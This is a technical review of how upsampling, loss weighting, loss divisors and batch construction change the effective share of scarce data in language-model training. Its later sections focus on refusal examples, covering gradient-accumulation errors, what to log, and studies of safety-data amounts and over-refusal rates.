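The overfitting is unsurprising given how often the Romanian data would repeat. Each step used up to 262,144 tokens per processor, or about 8,700 sentence pairs if a pair averages 30 tokens. Over 30,000 steps on one processor, a model would go through the Romanian data about 5 times at its natural share, 41 times at a temperature of 2 and 126 times at a temperature of 5.

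### Why upsampling was faster

Li and colleagues attribute the faster learning with upsampling to less noisy gradients. Their theory covers SGD, but they trained with Adam. Under Adam, loss weights also tend to shorten the average step, and higher target shares shorten it more. The paper lists one learning rate, 0.0005, for both methods, so the weighted models may have learned more slowly because their steps were too short. Under either explanation, the gap would widen with the temperature. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would help distinguish the two explanations.

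The large batches make both explanations less convincing. If the software mixes languages within a batch, Romanian would supply about 90 of the 8,700 pairs even at its natural share. Gradient noise and differences in Adam's step length should matter much less at that size than with one example per batch. Something else may have contributed, such as batches that held only one language.

The gradient measurement is also indirect, because it uses the variance of the gradient's length. Gradients that have the same length but point in different directions add to the gradient variance but not to the variance of the length. Making every gradient 1.9 times as long would raise the variance of the length 3.6-fold, the measured ratio, without increasing the noise relative to the average gradient.

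It is also unclear which weights Li and colleagues used. To match upsampling, each language's loss weight should be its sampling share divided by its natural share, but the paper describes multiplying the loss by the temperature-sampling probabilities. Taken literally, this gives weights of 0.29 for Romanian and 0.71 for Czech at a temperature of 5, which would push Romanian below its natural share. The larger gradient variance in the weighted runs suggests that Li and colleagues used the correct weights and described them loosely.

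The experiment therefore supports upsampling for a developer who will not retune the learning rate, but it doesn't show that upsampling would still perform better after retuning.

### Upsampling early, then stopping

Li and colleagues used these results to design a schedule called Cooldown. It samples languages at a temperature of 5 for the first half of training and in proportion to their natural shares of the data for the second half. The model learns the scarce languages quickly at first, and most of the repetition stops before it does much harm.

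They compared Cooldown with fixed temperatures and three other methods. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) limits how many times training repeats each language's data. Choi and colleagues train first on the languages with plenty of data and add those with little data later. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) trains a small model to find sampling proportions for a larger one.

In the translation test, the models translated from English into nine languages. The table shows average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations (higher is better), for the three languages with 1 million sentence pairs and the four with fewer than 300,000.

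| Sampling method | Three largest | Four smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Temperature of 5 throughout | 26.6 | 35.9 |
| UniMax | 26.7 | 35.6 |
| Scarce languages last | 26.7 | 35.8 |
| DoReMi | 26.7 | 35.1 |
| Cooldown | 28.0 | 36.1 |

Averages of the scores for individual languages show that Cooldown gained nearly 3 points over natural shares on the smallest languages and lost almost nothing on the largest. The paper's text gives a gain of 3.1 points for the scarce languages, while its summary column implies 2.0.

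A second test used language models trained on English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili. Sampling each language at its natural share of the data gave the lowest validation loss on English, 2.67, but a loss of 4.09 on Swahili. Cooldown had losses of 2.75 on English and 2.94 on Swahili. DoReMi did worse than Cooldown on English (2.89) but slightly better on Swahili (2.89) and Chinese (2.51 against 2.56). These figures do not match the table's caption, which lists Cooldown as best on all three scarcer languages.

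Experiments have supported both early and late upsampling. Li and colleagues, training on Chinese and Romanian, found that upsampling Romanian in the first half of training worked better than upsampling it in the second, with little harm to performance in Chinese. Choi and colleagues had earlier found that adding scarce data late worked better than a fixed mixture. Both findings could be true, because either schedule repeats the scarce data less than upsampling throughout training does.

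Cooldown might also weaken a model's tendency to refuse, because the model would see few refusals and many helpful replies in the second half of training. The translation tests had no comparable conflict between languages. Cooldown also lowers the average share of refusals. If a developer samples them at 10% in the first half and 2% in the second, they average only 6%. To average 10%, they would need a share of 18% in the first half.

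### Loss weights in a small model, sampling shares in a large one

DoReMi uses both methods, one after the other. Xie and colleagues applied it to the Pile, a dataset with 22 sources such as web pages, Wikipedia and computer code:

1. They trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the dataset's default shares.
2. They trained a second model of the same size, the proxy, on batches drawn equally from all sources. At each step, they raised the loss weights of the sources where the proxy's loss was furthest above the reference model's.
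3. They averaged each source's weight over the run and used the results as sampling shares for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The large model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on downstream tasks than one trained on the default shares, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one.

The method assumes that good loss weights for a small model are also good sampling shares for a large one. Xie and colleagues tested part of this assumption by training the final model at the same size as the proxy. The table gives the average log-perplexity, which is the loss per token, so lower is better:

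| Model size | Default shares | Loss weights (the proxy) | Sampling at the learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.32 | 2.27 | 2.13 |
| 1 billion | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.83 |

The model trained by sampling was better than the loss-weighted model at both sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the loss-weighted model was also worse than the default on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference between loss weighting and resampling explains the gap between the two models.

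The variance formulas make this plausible. At 280 million parameters, the learned share for the largest source, a collection of web pages, was 61%. The proxy drew 1 in 22 examples from it, so its matched weight would be about 13. If all sources had equally long gradients, the learned shares would make the second moment 8.5 times as large under weighting as under sampling. A batch of 512 weighted examples would then have an effective sample size of about 60. The weighted model was also trained on less of the web text, at most 5 billion tokens compared with 64 billion for the sampled model.

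But some of the gap may come from the proxy's changing weights. They shifted at every step toward whichever sources were doing worst, while the final model trained on one fixed mixture.

DoReMi can still find useful shares when the proxy is poor. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a log-perplexity of 1.54 with the 1-billion-parameter proxy's shares, which was better than the 1.64 with the default shares but worse than the 1.40 with the smaller proxy's shares. *XDoGE* (2025) similarly learns a weight for each language in multilingual training and then samples the data by those weights. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead fits functions that predict a model's performance from the proportions of its training data.

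### A comparison in reinforcement learning

Newer head-to-head tests of the two methods in large language models seem to be scarce. A related comparison comes from reinforcement learning, where a language model is rewarded for its answers to a set of prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) emphasises hard prompts by a factor of 1/p, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. One version applies the whole factor through sampling. A hybrid version samples in proportion to 1/√p and multiplies the gradient by 1/√p. For a prompt that the model solves 4% of the time, the first version samples 25 times as often, while the hybrid samples 5 times as often and multiplies the gradient by 5.

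The average reward per prompt was similar in both versions, but with pure sampling the average reward within the batches eventually fell, because hard prompts filled them and easy ones were drawn too rarely. The choice of prompts partly explains that fall, so it doesn't prove that the model got worse. The paper recommends more moderate sampling so that the batches still cover a wide range of prompts. A developer with very rare refusals could split the emphasis in the same way.

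### Mixing sources within each batch

Two training runs can draw the same share of examples from each source but group them into batches differently. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 750 million parameters on six sources of English text, with an equal share for each source. In one run, every batch contained examples from all six sources. In the other two, each batch came from a single source, chosen in rotation in one run and at random in the other.

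| Batches | Average accuracy on four tests | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All six sources | 46.4% | 12.77 |
| One source, in rotation | 44.3% | 12.98 |
| One source, at random | 42.7% | 12.99 |

Mixed batches also gave the lowest average perplexity in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on English, Hindi and German. The average objective was the same in every run, so the difference in perplexity came from how the batches were arranged. For refusals, this result and gradient clipping are both reasons to check how the data loader fills each batch.

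PiKE changes the sampling shares during training. It gives a source more of each batch when its average gradient is large, and less when its gradients are noisy. Unlike the least-noise sampling rule for SGD, PiKE doesn't use loss weights to correct for the new shares, so the objective changes too. Starting from equal shares, PiKE raised average accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 46.5% for DoReMi, but its perplexity of 13.22 was worse than with plain mixing.

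In the test with three languages, PiKE lowered perplexity on English but raised it on German from 9.29 to 13.87. A version designed for fairness largely avoided the increase on German. A developer who lets an algorithm adjust the share of refusals should therefore consider setting a minimum share.

### Weights based on each example's loss

Loss weights can also vary from one example to the next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model often sees each example only once, so an algorithm can't use the loss from an earlier pass to decide whether to show an example again. It can instead weight the example by its current loss, which the model computes before the update anyway. Liang and colleagues note that weighting requires computing at least the loss for every example, while data selection can skip excluded examples entirely.

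Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested several such schemes. The best one gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts well. It rescales each loss to a number h between −1 and 1, computes s = min(h + 1, 1), and sets the weight to

w_i = exp(s_i/r) / Σ exp(s_j/r)

where the sum runs over the batch. All examples with h above zero get the same weight, so an outlier with an extreme loss can't dominate. The setting r starts high, which makes the weights nearly equal, and falls during training. At r = 1, the easiest example gets 37% of the weight of a hard one.

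A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 175 billion tokens, averaged 51.1% across 19 tasks with this scheme and 49.8% without it, improving on 14 of them. At 1.4 billion parameters, the average rose from 46.6% to 47.6%. At 300 million parameters, the average loss over seven sources fell from 3.13 to 3.10, but the loss on computer code rose from 1.66 to 1.72. When Sow and colleagues added the scheme to DoReMi's sampling shares, average accuracy rose from 41.0% to 41.5%, so a developer can set shares by sampling and still weight individual examples.

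These gains are modest, and the experiments did not compare the scheme with upsampling. Still, the results show that mild loss weights can help in pretraining at a fairly large scale. The theory behind the scheme requires that no example gets more than twice the uniform weight, so refusals with a natural share of 2% could count for at most 4% of the objective. If the model already predicted refusals well, the scheme would lower their share. The scheme is meant to make training more efficient, so a developer with a fixed target share would need another method.

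### What a repeated example is worth

Upsampling a scarce group usually means repeating it. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that, at a fixed compute budget, training for about four epochs on the same text was nearly as good as training on the same number of tokens of new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes how they modelled this: they replaced the training token count with a smaller amount of "effective data", to which each extra pass adds less.

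Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats by comparing models trained on repeated web text with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about

2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. In the measurements, this point came after four to five epochs for up to 20 tokens per parameter and after about ten epochs at 300. The extra loss compared with fresh data, in bits per byte, was about

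0.0203·z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)·N/U

where R is the number of epochs, U is the number of unique tokens and N now includes the model's token embeddings. The cost therefore grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks with the amount of unique text per parameter.

When the amount of text is fixed, larger models tolerate less repetition. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near 4. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports a related result for linear regression, where the number of useful epochs grows with dataset size.

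Upsampling refusals repeats only a small part of the data, which raises loss less. Chai and Xiong found that the increase in loss was roughly proportional to a^1.63·z^0.53, where a is the share of training taken up by the repeated group and z applies to that group alone. In a model with 45 million parameters, filling half of the training budget with text repeated eight times raised loss by 0.032 bits per byte. By the fitted rule, filling 10% with text repeated five times would raise it by about a tenth as much. This estimate is an extrapolation, and it concerns the prediction of general text, which can stay good while a model memorises its refusals.

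The arrangement of the repeats matters too:

- Going through each block of data several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.
- For the same number of extra exposures, showing a larger set of examples twice was slightly better than showing a smaller set four times.
- Predictable text tolerated fewer repeats. On computer code, the most predictable source, the loss after 16 epochs was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while on books it was still at its lowest.
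- Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass reduced the loss after 8 or more epochs but increased it after 4 or fewer.

Chai and Xiong also measured memorisation as the gap between the loss on unseen text and the loss on training text, which grew fastest on predictable sources. Refusals that reuse a few stock phrases may behave the same way, which would be a reason to vary their wording before repeating them many times. However, the models were small and trained without weight decay, and weight decay reduces the harm from repetition.

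These results do not show that upweighting the loss is safer than duplicating examples. Chai and Xiong compared repeated text with fresh text, but a developer with only 2,000 refusals has no fresh ones to add under either method. A weight of 5 avoids four extra passes, but it still makes the model learn more from the same limited set. The missing experiment would compare five passes over the refusals with one pass at five times the weight, with the learning rate tuned for each.

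Chung and colleagues limit repetition by capping the number of passes over the data in each language. Their method beat temperature sampling at several model sizes. In the refusal example, a cap of four passes would allow 8,000 refusals in a run of 100,000 examples, or 8%. The developer could then reach the 10% target by giving refusals a loss weight of about 1.28 and leaving other examples at 1.

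### Why small trial runs can mislead

Developers often choose sampling shares with short trial runs. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows that these runs can be badly misleading when one source is scarce. The researchers mixed about 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia text with web pages and looked for the Wikipedia share that gave the lowest loss on new Wikipedia text. A short run repeats the Wikipedia text only a few times even at a high share, so it makes a high share look better than it would be in a long run.

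For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share in a trial with about one-sixteenth of the full training budget was off by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Zhou and colleagues also cut the Wikipedia text to one-sixteenth, so that the number of repeats matched the full run, the error fell to 0.10. But this correction did worse than the ordinary trial for a model with 30 million parameters. Extrapolating from ordinary trials of several lengths also worked well, though it took more training.

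In the refusal example, a trial with one-sixteenth of the steps should use 125 of the 2,000 refusals and one-sixteenth of the other examples. Otherwise the developer could pick a share of refusals that works in the trial but repeats them too often in the full run. Zhou and colleagues point out that methods such as DoReMi also learn their weights without modelling repetition.

Fine-tuning may tolerate many more repeats than pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many epochs on a small set of long, step-by-step solutions with one epoch on a larger set, using the same number of updates. Repeating the small set could give better results. In a test with 200 solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model also lost less of its general knowledge with repetition. Developers usually teach refusals in fine-tuning too, but a long solution gives the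 model far more tokens to learn from than a refusal of one or two sentences.

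## How token counts set the weight of short refusals

A refusal is usually much shorter than a helpful answer, and a language model's loss on an example is a sum over its tokens. Training code has to divide that sum by some number, and the divisor affects how much each example counts, even if the developer sets no weights. With one common divisor, refusals that make up 10% of the examples count for about 1% of the objective.

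### Three ways to average the loss

Call the tokens that enter the loss target tokens. Let n_i be their number in example i, and S_i the sum of their losses. For a batch of B examples, token averaging gives every target token the same weight:

L = Σ S_i / Σ n_i

Per-example averaging takes the mean within each example first:

L = (1/B)·Σ (S_i / n_i)

Large batches often don't fit in memory, so the software splits them into K micro-batches. It runs these on separate devices, or one after another while adding up the gradients, which is called gradient accumulation. Some code averages over the tokens in each micro-batch and then over the micro-batches:

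L = (1/K)·Σ_k (sum of S_i in micro-batch k / sum of n_i in micro-batch k)

Suppose that every refusal has 40 target tokens and every other answer has 400. Under token averaging, refusals are 2% of the examples but have only 0.2% of the weight in the loss. Upsampling them to 10% of the examples raises that to 1.1%, as do loss weights of 5 on refusals and 0.918 on other answers. To reach 10% of the tokens, refusals would have to make up about 53% of the examples. A developer who keeps all the ordinary examples would have to show each refusal about 54 times per epoch, or else give each refusal token a weight of about 54 and leave the other tokens at 1. The a/f matching rule still works if f is the refusals' natural share of the tokens, 0.2%, which gives matched weights of 49 for refusals and 0.90 for other answers.

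Under per-example averaging, 2% of the examples have 2% of the weight, so weights of 5 and 0.918 have the effect the developer intended. Switching from token averaging to per-example averaging makes each refusal token count ten times as much relative to the other tokens, so the switch is a form of loss upweighting.

With micro-batch averaging, the refusals' share depends on how many examples each micro-batch holds. For random micro-batches, the average shares are:

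| Examples per micro-batch | Refusals are 2% of examples | Refusals are 10% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.26% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.23% | 1.3% |
| Whole batch | 0.20% | 1.1% |

A developer who gets a bigger processor and raises the micro-batch size from one example to two would cut the refusals' weight to between a fifth and a quarter of what it was, without changing the data.

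### Tokens the model already predicts

The refusals' share of the loss terms can also differ from their share of the gradient, because a token's gradient shrinks as the model gives that token a higher probability. Many refusals use stock phrases that are easy to predict after the first word or two. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 50% and each of the others 98%. If we measure each token's contribution to the gradient by the probability left for wrong tokens, the first token contributes 0.5 and the other 39 contribute 0.78 together. The first token, which commits the model to refusing, therefore contributes 39% of the total.

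Once the refusal's first token also reaches 98% probability, the average push per token is 0.02, compared with 0.3 in an ordinary answer whose tokens average 70%. Even under per-example averaging, the refusal would then have a fifteenth of the answer's effect. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes a similar concentration in models fine-tuned on long reasoning, where a small number of high-loss tokens supplied most of the signal after training.

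Short responses can also have more influence than their share suggests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found consistently high losses on the first and last tokens of short responses. The model had been trained mostly on long responses, so it assigned a low probability to the text ending so soon. If those two tokens have a loss of 3 each and all others 0.5, the average loss is 0.51 for a 400-token answer, 0.63 for a 40-token refusal and 1.5 for a five-token one. Very short refusals could therefore have large gradients under per-example averaging, at least until the model learns to predict them.

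### Masking, packing and truncation

Fine-tuning code usually masks the prompt, so only the response enters the loss. Without masking, a refusal example also trains the model to predict the harmful request. If requests average 60 tokens, refusal examples make up 0.44% of the loss terms instead of 0.2%, but more than half of those terms come from the requests. Under per-example averaging, the refusal text's share of the weight drops from 2% to 0.8%.

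Partial masking can sometimes help. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) trained models on data with short responses and varied the weight on prompt tokens. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 worked better on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 worked better for long answers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) also found that a low-to-moderate prompt weight worked best across five models. Neither finding is specifically about refusals.

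Packing joins several examples into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. If the code averages the loss within each pack and then across packs, an example's weight depends on what else is in its pack. In a batch of two packs, one might hold only a refusal to a request about a very long document, while the other holds nine ordinary examples and a refusal. The first refusal gets 50% of the batch's weight and the second gets 0.55%, although both have 40 target tokens.

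*LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024) corrects this by multiplying each example's summed loss by K/(n_i·M), where K is the number of packs and M is the number of examples in the batch. Adding up the results within each pack and averaging over packs then gives exactly the per-example average. In the two-pack batch, each of the 11 examples would get 9.1% of the weight.

Truncation cuts long sequences to a maximum length. If it shortened every ordinary answer from 400 tokens to 200, the refusals' share under token averaging would double to 0.4%. But it can remove a refusal completely if the request is long, for example when someone hides a harmful instruction in a document. In *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), 40 of 61,135 examples had no target tokens left after truncation at 2,048 tokens. That is a tiny share of the dataset, but it could be a large share of a rare category of refusals.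 *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) removes such examples before training, which makes the example counts accurate, but the model still doesn't learn from those responses.

### The gradient-accumulation error

For years, widely used training libraries averaged the loss within each micro-batch, though users expected one average over the whole batch. In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, credit Zhaofeng with discovering the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. The Hans kept the total batch at 16 examples and varied the number of accumulation steps. More steps always gave a higher training loss. When they removed the division by token counts, the loss curves matched, which showed that the divisor, not rounding error, was the cause.

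Their post also has a proof that the faulty loss is higher for four examples in two micro-batches, unless the lengths are equal. The proof assumes both micro-batches have the same summed loss regardless of length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss is higher only if micro-batches with fewer tokens have a higher loss per token. The high loss on the first and last tokens of short responses makes this likely in practice.

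The Hans worked with Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, to correct its training code within days. According to the library's documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, the trainer now divides the loss by the total number of target tokens across all the micro-batches. A custom loss function has to accept this count and divide by it, or the trainer falls back to dividing by the number of accumulation steps. A developer who writes a custom loss to upweight refusals could therefore bring the error back. A similar error can arise when training on several devices, since each device may count only its own tokens.

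With one example per micro-batch, the error gave refusals 2% of the weight, and the correction reduces that to 0.2%. Rerunning an old recipe with the same data and settings on a corrected library could therefore produce a model that refuses less reliably. Some papers still use micro-batches of one. *Beyond Distribution Matching* trained with one example per device and 16 accumulation steps. *SPECTRUM* (2026), a paper on training a model on its own outputs, also used micro-batches of one but describes the resulting per-example averaging as an explicit choice.

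### Comparisons of the averages

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open chatbots, noticed the error when models trained in their own framework did worse than models they had trained in other settings. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that they switched to a summed loss, which has no divisor and weights all tokens equally. Equal token weights generally gave better results on their early data mixtures. When they tested summed and averaged losses at several learning rates, a summed loss at 5 × 10⁻⁶ did best. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which uses the same framework, says that summing prevents short examples from having a disproportionate influence. This is a drawback for developers who want to emphasise short refusals.

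Summing also makes gradients much larger. *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025) reports gradient norms of around 100,000 with summed losses on long sequences. Clipping at a typical limit of 1 would scale every batch gradient down to the same norm, so batches with more tokens would no longer count for more.

The same paper compared four divisors on Llama 3.1 8B, using a mix of general and long-document data (higher scores are better):

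| Divisor | General tasks | Retrieval from 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (summed loss) | 56.7 | 65.2 |
| Tokens in each example | 55.5 | 46.1 |
| Tokens in the local batch | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Local batch size × average tokens per example in the whole batch | 58.2 | 70.8 |

If every device handles the same number of examples, the divisor with the best scores gives exact token averaging over the whole batch. Dividing by the tokens in the local batch gives the micro-batch average, so the accumulation error may explain its lower scores. For scale, five Tülu 3 models of the same size that differed only in their random seeds scored between 59.8 and 60.1 on a different set of tests. All four runs in the comparison used the same learning rate, which put the summed loss at a disadvantage.

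Other results depend on the length of the output. *LongWriter* (2024), which trained models to write texts of more than 10,000 words, chose token averaging because per-example averaging hurt performance on long outputs. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) tested a mix of the two, averaging over tokens within small groups of examples and then over the groups. When the groups shrank from 32 examples to 4, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell from 74.7 to 67.6. The median reply length also fell, from 941 to 865. The shorter replies may explain part of the drop in score, because AlpacaEval is known to favour long ones.

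Token averaging has the opposite weakness. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes an open model from NVIDIA, reports that a single stage of fine-tuning made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. Refusing a request that comes with a long document is one such task. The developers then used token averaging in a first stage and per-example averaging in a second, which restored performance on those tasks and kept the model's reasoning ability. However, the second stage also added longer training data and used a smaller batch, and the paper does not report the effect of the averaging change separately.

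A compromise is to weight each example by the square root of its number of target tokens. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) adopts this because token averaging lets long examples dominate, while per-example averaging encourages short answers. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), on a model for text and images, puts the options into one formula:

L = Σ_i (n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α)·(S_i / n_i)

Setting α to 1 gives token averaging, 0 gives per-example averaging and 1/2 gives the square-root rule. Under the square-root rule, refusals that make up 2% of the examples would have 0.64% of the weight. To have 10% of the weight, they would need to make up 26% of the examples, about half the share needed under token averaging.

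The Youtu-VL developers trained one model with α = 1 and one with α = 1/2, the square-root rule, on 100 billion tokens each. Both averaged 61.90 on text tasks. The average on image tasks rose from 61.81 with α = 1 to 62.54 with α = 1/2, almost entirely because the model got better at locating objects in images. Answers on those tasks are often only a few coordinates, which would explain the gain, but the experiment didn't separate results by answer length.

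Some developers balance types of data directly. *MusTBench* (2026), which covers questions about music, averages the loss within each answer, then within each type of question, and gives every type in the batch equal weight. If refusals were one of two types, they would get half the weight in any batch that contained one. If 2% of examples were refusals and each batch held 50 examples, 64% of batches would contain a refusal, so refusals would get 32% of the weight on average. This share would change with the batch size.

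### What to log

A developer can compare the intended share with the actual one by logging four quantities for each group: examples, target tokens, summed loss and gradient norm. The developer should count tokens after masking, packing and truncation. With 100,000 sampled examples, refusals upsampled to 10%, and average token losses of 0.2 for refusals and 1.0 for other answers, the log would contain:

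| Quantity | Refusals | Other examples | Refusals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Target tokens | 400,000 | 36,000,000 | 1.1% |
| Summed loss | 80,000 | 36,000,000 | 0.22% |

The developer can calculate the refusals' actual share of the objective by adding up their tokens' weights in the final loss, after applying every divisor. With token averaging and no loss weights, this equals their share of the tokens, 1.1%, rather than their share of the summed loss.

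Measuring a group's gradient norm takes a separate backward pass over that group's part of the loss, using the whole batch's divisor. Doing this only every few hundred steps adds little compute. A handful of refusals gives a noisy gradient, so a larger fixed sample is better for tracking changes. The two groups' norms don't add up to the norm of the combined gradient, because the gradients may point in different directions. The combined norm is also worth logging before and after clipping.

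A small test in a Hugging Face forum thread, *How should I balance learning rate and data sampling during CPT*, shows how much these measures can differ. The poster trained a 135-million-parameter model on web text and reasoning conversations, with the sampling probability of the conversations set to 5%. The conversations made up 6.0% of micro-batches, 7.1% of input tokens and 2.4% of target tokens, mainly because they were long and the code masked everything except the assistant's replies. The code gave every micro-batch equal weight, so the conversations' share of the objective was probably closer to 6% than to 2.4%. The thread also recommends logging how many unique examples there are, how often each repeats, and how many the software truncates.

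Loss curves for the whole dataset are a poor substitute for these logs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns against comparing loss levels between its training stages, because each stage changed the mix of sources, the packing and the share of assistant tokens. If a developer raises the share of easily predicted refusals, the average loss can fall even if the model hasn't improved on refusals or on other responses. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of held-out refusals, with the same masking and divisor each time, avoids this problem.

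## Experiments on the amount of safety and refusal data

A few hundred refusal examples can be enough to train a small chatbot to decline most plainly harmful requests. Adding more improves results on simple safety tests only slightly, and usually makes the model decline more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal). Most of this evidence comes from adding new refusal examples, so it is only indirect evidence about upsampling, which repeats existing ones.

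Adding safety data can change three things: the number of distinct examples, how often the model sees each one, and their share of each batch. With 2,000 refusals among 100,000 examples, writing 8,889 new refusals adds distinct examples and raises the share of refusals to 10%. Upsampling the existing refusals to the same share shows the model each one more often but adds no distinct examples. Training for five epochs instead of one also shows each refusal more often, but leaves the share at 2%. Subsampling the ordinary examples raises the share without adding or repeating any refusals.

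### Early dose studies

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 distinct safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. The safety examples made up between 0.5% and 9.1% of the training set, so their number and share rose together. The team fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters for four epochs on each mixture, and the results were similar for all three.

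Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions in a manual check. The average harmfulness score, assigned by a separate model, began to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Ability barely changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000, and scores on two other tests changed by 0.3 points or less.

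The model was also less safe when the harmful requests in training were phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") than when they were phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Copying the questions would presumably not have closed this gap, because the copies would also have been questions.

Meta ran a larger test for its report *Llama 2* (2023). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Adding all the safety examples made them 10% of the data, the same as the target share for refusals in the running example. As in the LLaMA study, the number of distinct safety examples rose along with their share of the data, and every model trained for two epochs.

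The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Both scores came from reward models, which are trained to rate replies, so they don't measure how often the model gave harmful answers. False refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts (from one refusal to eight), and from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack" (a sweet). In one example from the report, a prompt asks for jokes for a comedy roast. The model trained with a tenth of the safety data wrote the jokes and added a reminder not to hurt anyone, but the model trained with half of the data declined.

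*MART* (2023), a paper on training a chatbot against automatically generated attacks, varied the amount of data by changing how good an example had to be to enter the training set. The larger training sets therefore also contained worse examples. Performance didn't rise steadily with the number of examples, though safety and helpfulness stayed fairly stable over the whole range.

### How studies measure over-refusal

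Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. XSTest, which many studies use, consists of harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill weeds. OKTest and PHTest are similar. A model can often refuse prompts like these and still rarely refuse ordinary users. If one in 100 real requests were as borderline as those in the Llama 2 test, the model trained on all the safety data would wrongly refuse about 0.3% of all requests.

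Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which *FalseReject* (2025) criticises because it can miss subtle refusals. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese model, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) read six replies to harmful requests that their phrase search had counted as failures to refuse. Four were refusals in unexpected words, and only one was a real safety failure.

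A refusal can also be partial. *FalseReject* sorts replies into direct refusals, full compliance and "safe partial compliance", in which the model engages with the request but leaves out anything harmful. For harmful requests, its main measure counts both direct refusals and safe partial compliance as successes.

Many newer studies use a language model as the judge, and the judge's instructions can change the results. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used instructions that count a warning followed by the requested information as compliance when the request is harmful, but as a refusal when it is harmless. Both rules are reasonable, since a warning doesn't undo harm and few people want a lecture in response to a harmless request. But the rule for harmless requests produces higher over-refusal rates than counting only flat refusals would. The judge may also refuse to score some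 prompts. In tests by Menezes and colleagues, it refused to score two of six safety prompts whatever the reply was, so the average covered only the other four.

### Larger doses and the wording of refusals

Kim and Kim tested much higher shares of safety data than the early studies. They fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 distinct safety examples. If every run used all the general examples, the safety share ranged from 20% to 67%. They also wrote each refusal in three ways: a bare statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), an explanation of the problem with no statement of refusal, and a statement followed by an explanation.

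The table shows over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest combined, in per cent, with 256 and then 2,048 safety examples:

| Model | Statement only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 → 82 | 35 → 34 | 60 → 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 → 57 | 24 → 34 | 48 → 52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 → 61 | 32 → 41 | 52 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 → 81 | 29 → 44 | 53 → 63 |

More data raised over-refusal in 11 of the 12 cases. It could improve safety only slightly on direct harmful requests, because the models complied with at most 6% of them with the least data and at most 4% with the most. But with 256 safety examples, the Llama and Mistral models still complied with 15% to 27% of requests in four harder test sets, which include attempts to trick the model. The comparison of data amounts left out these harder tests, so more data may have had benefits that weren't measured.

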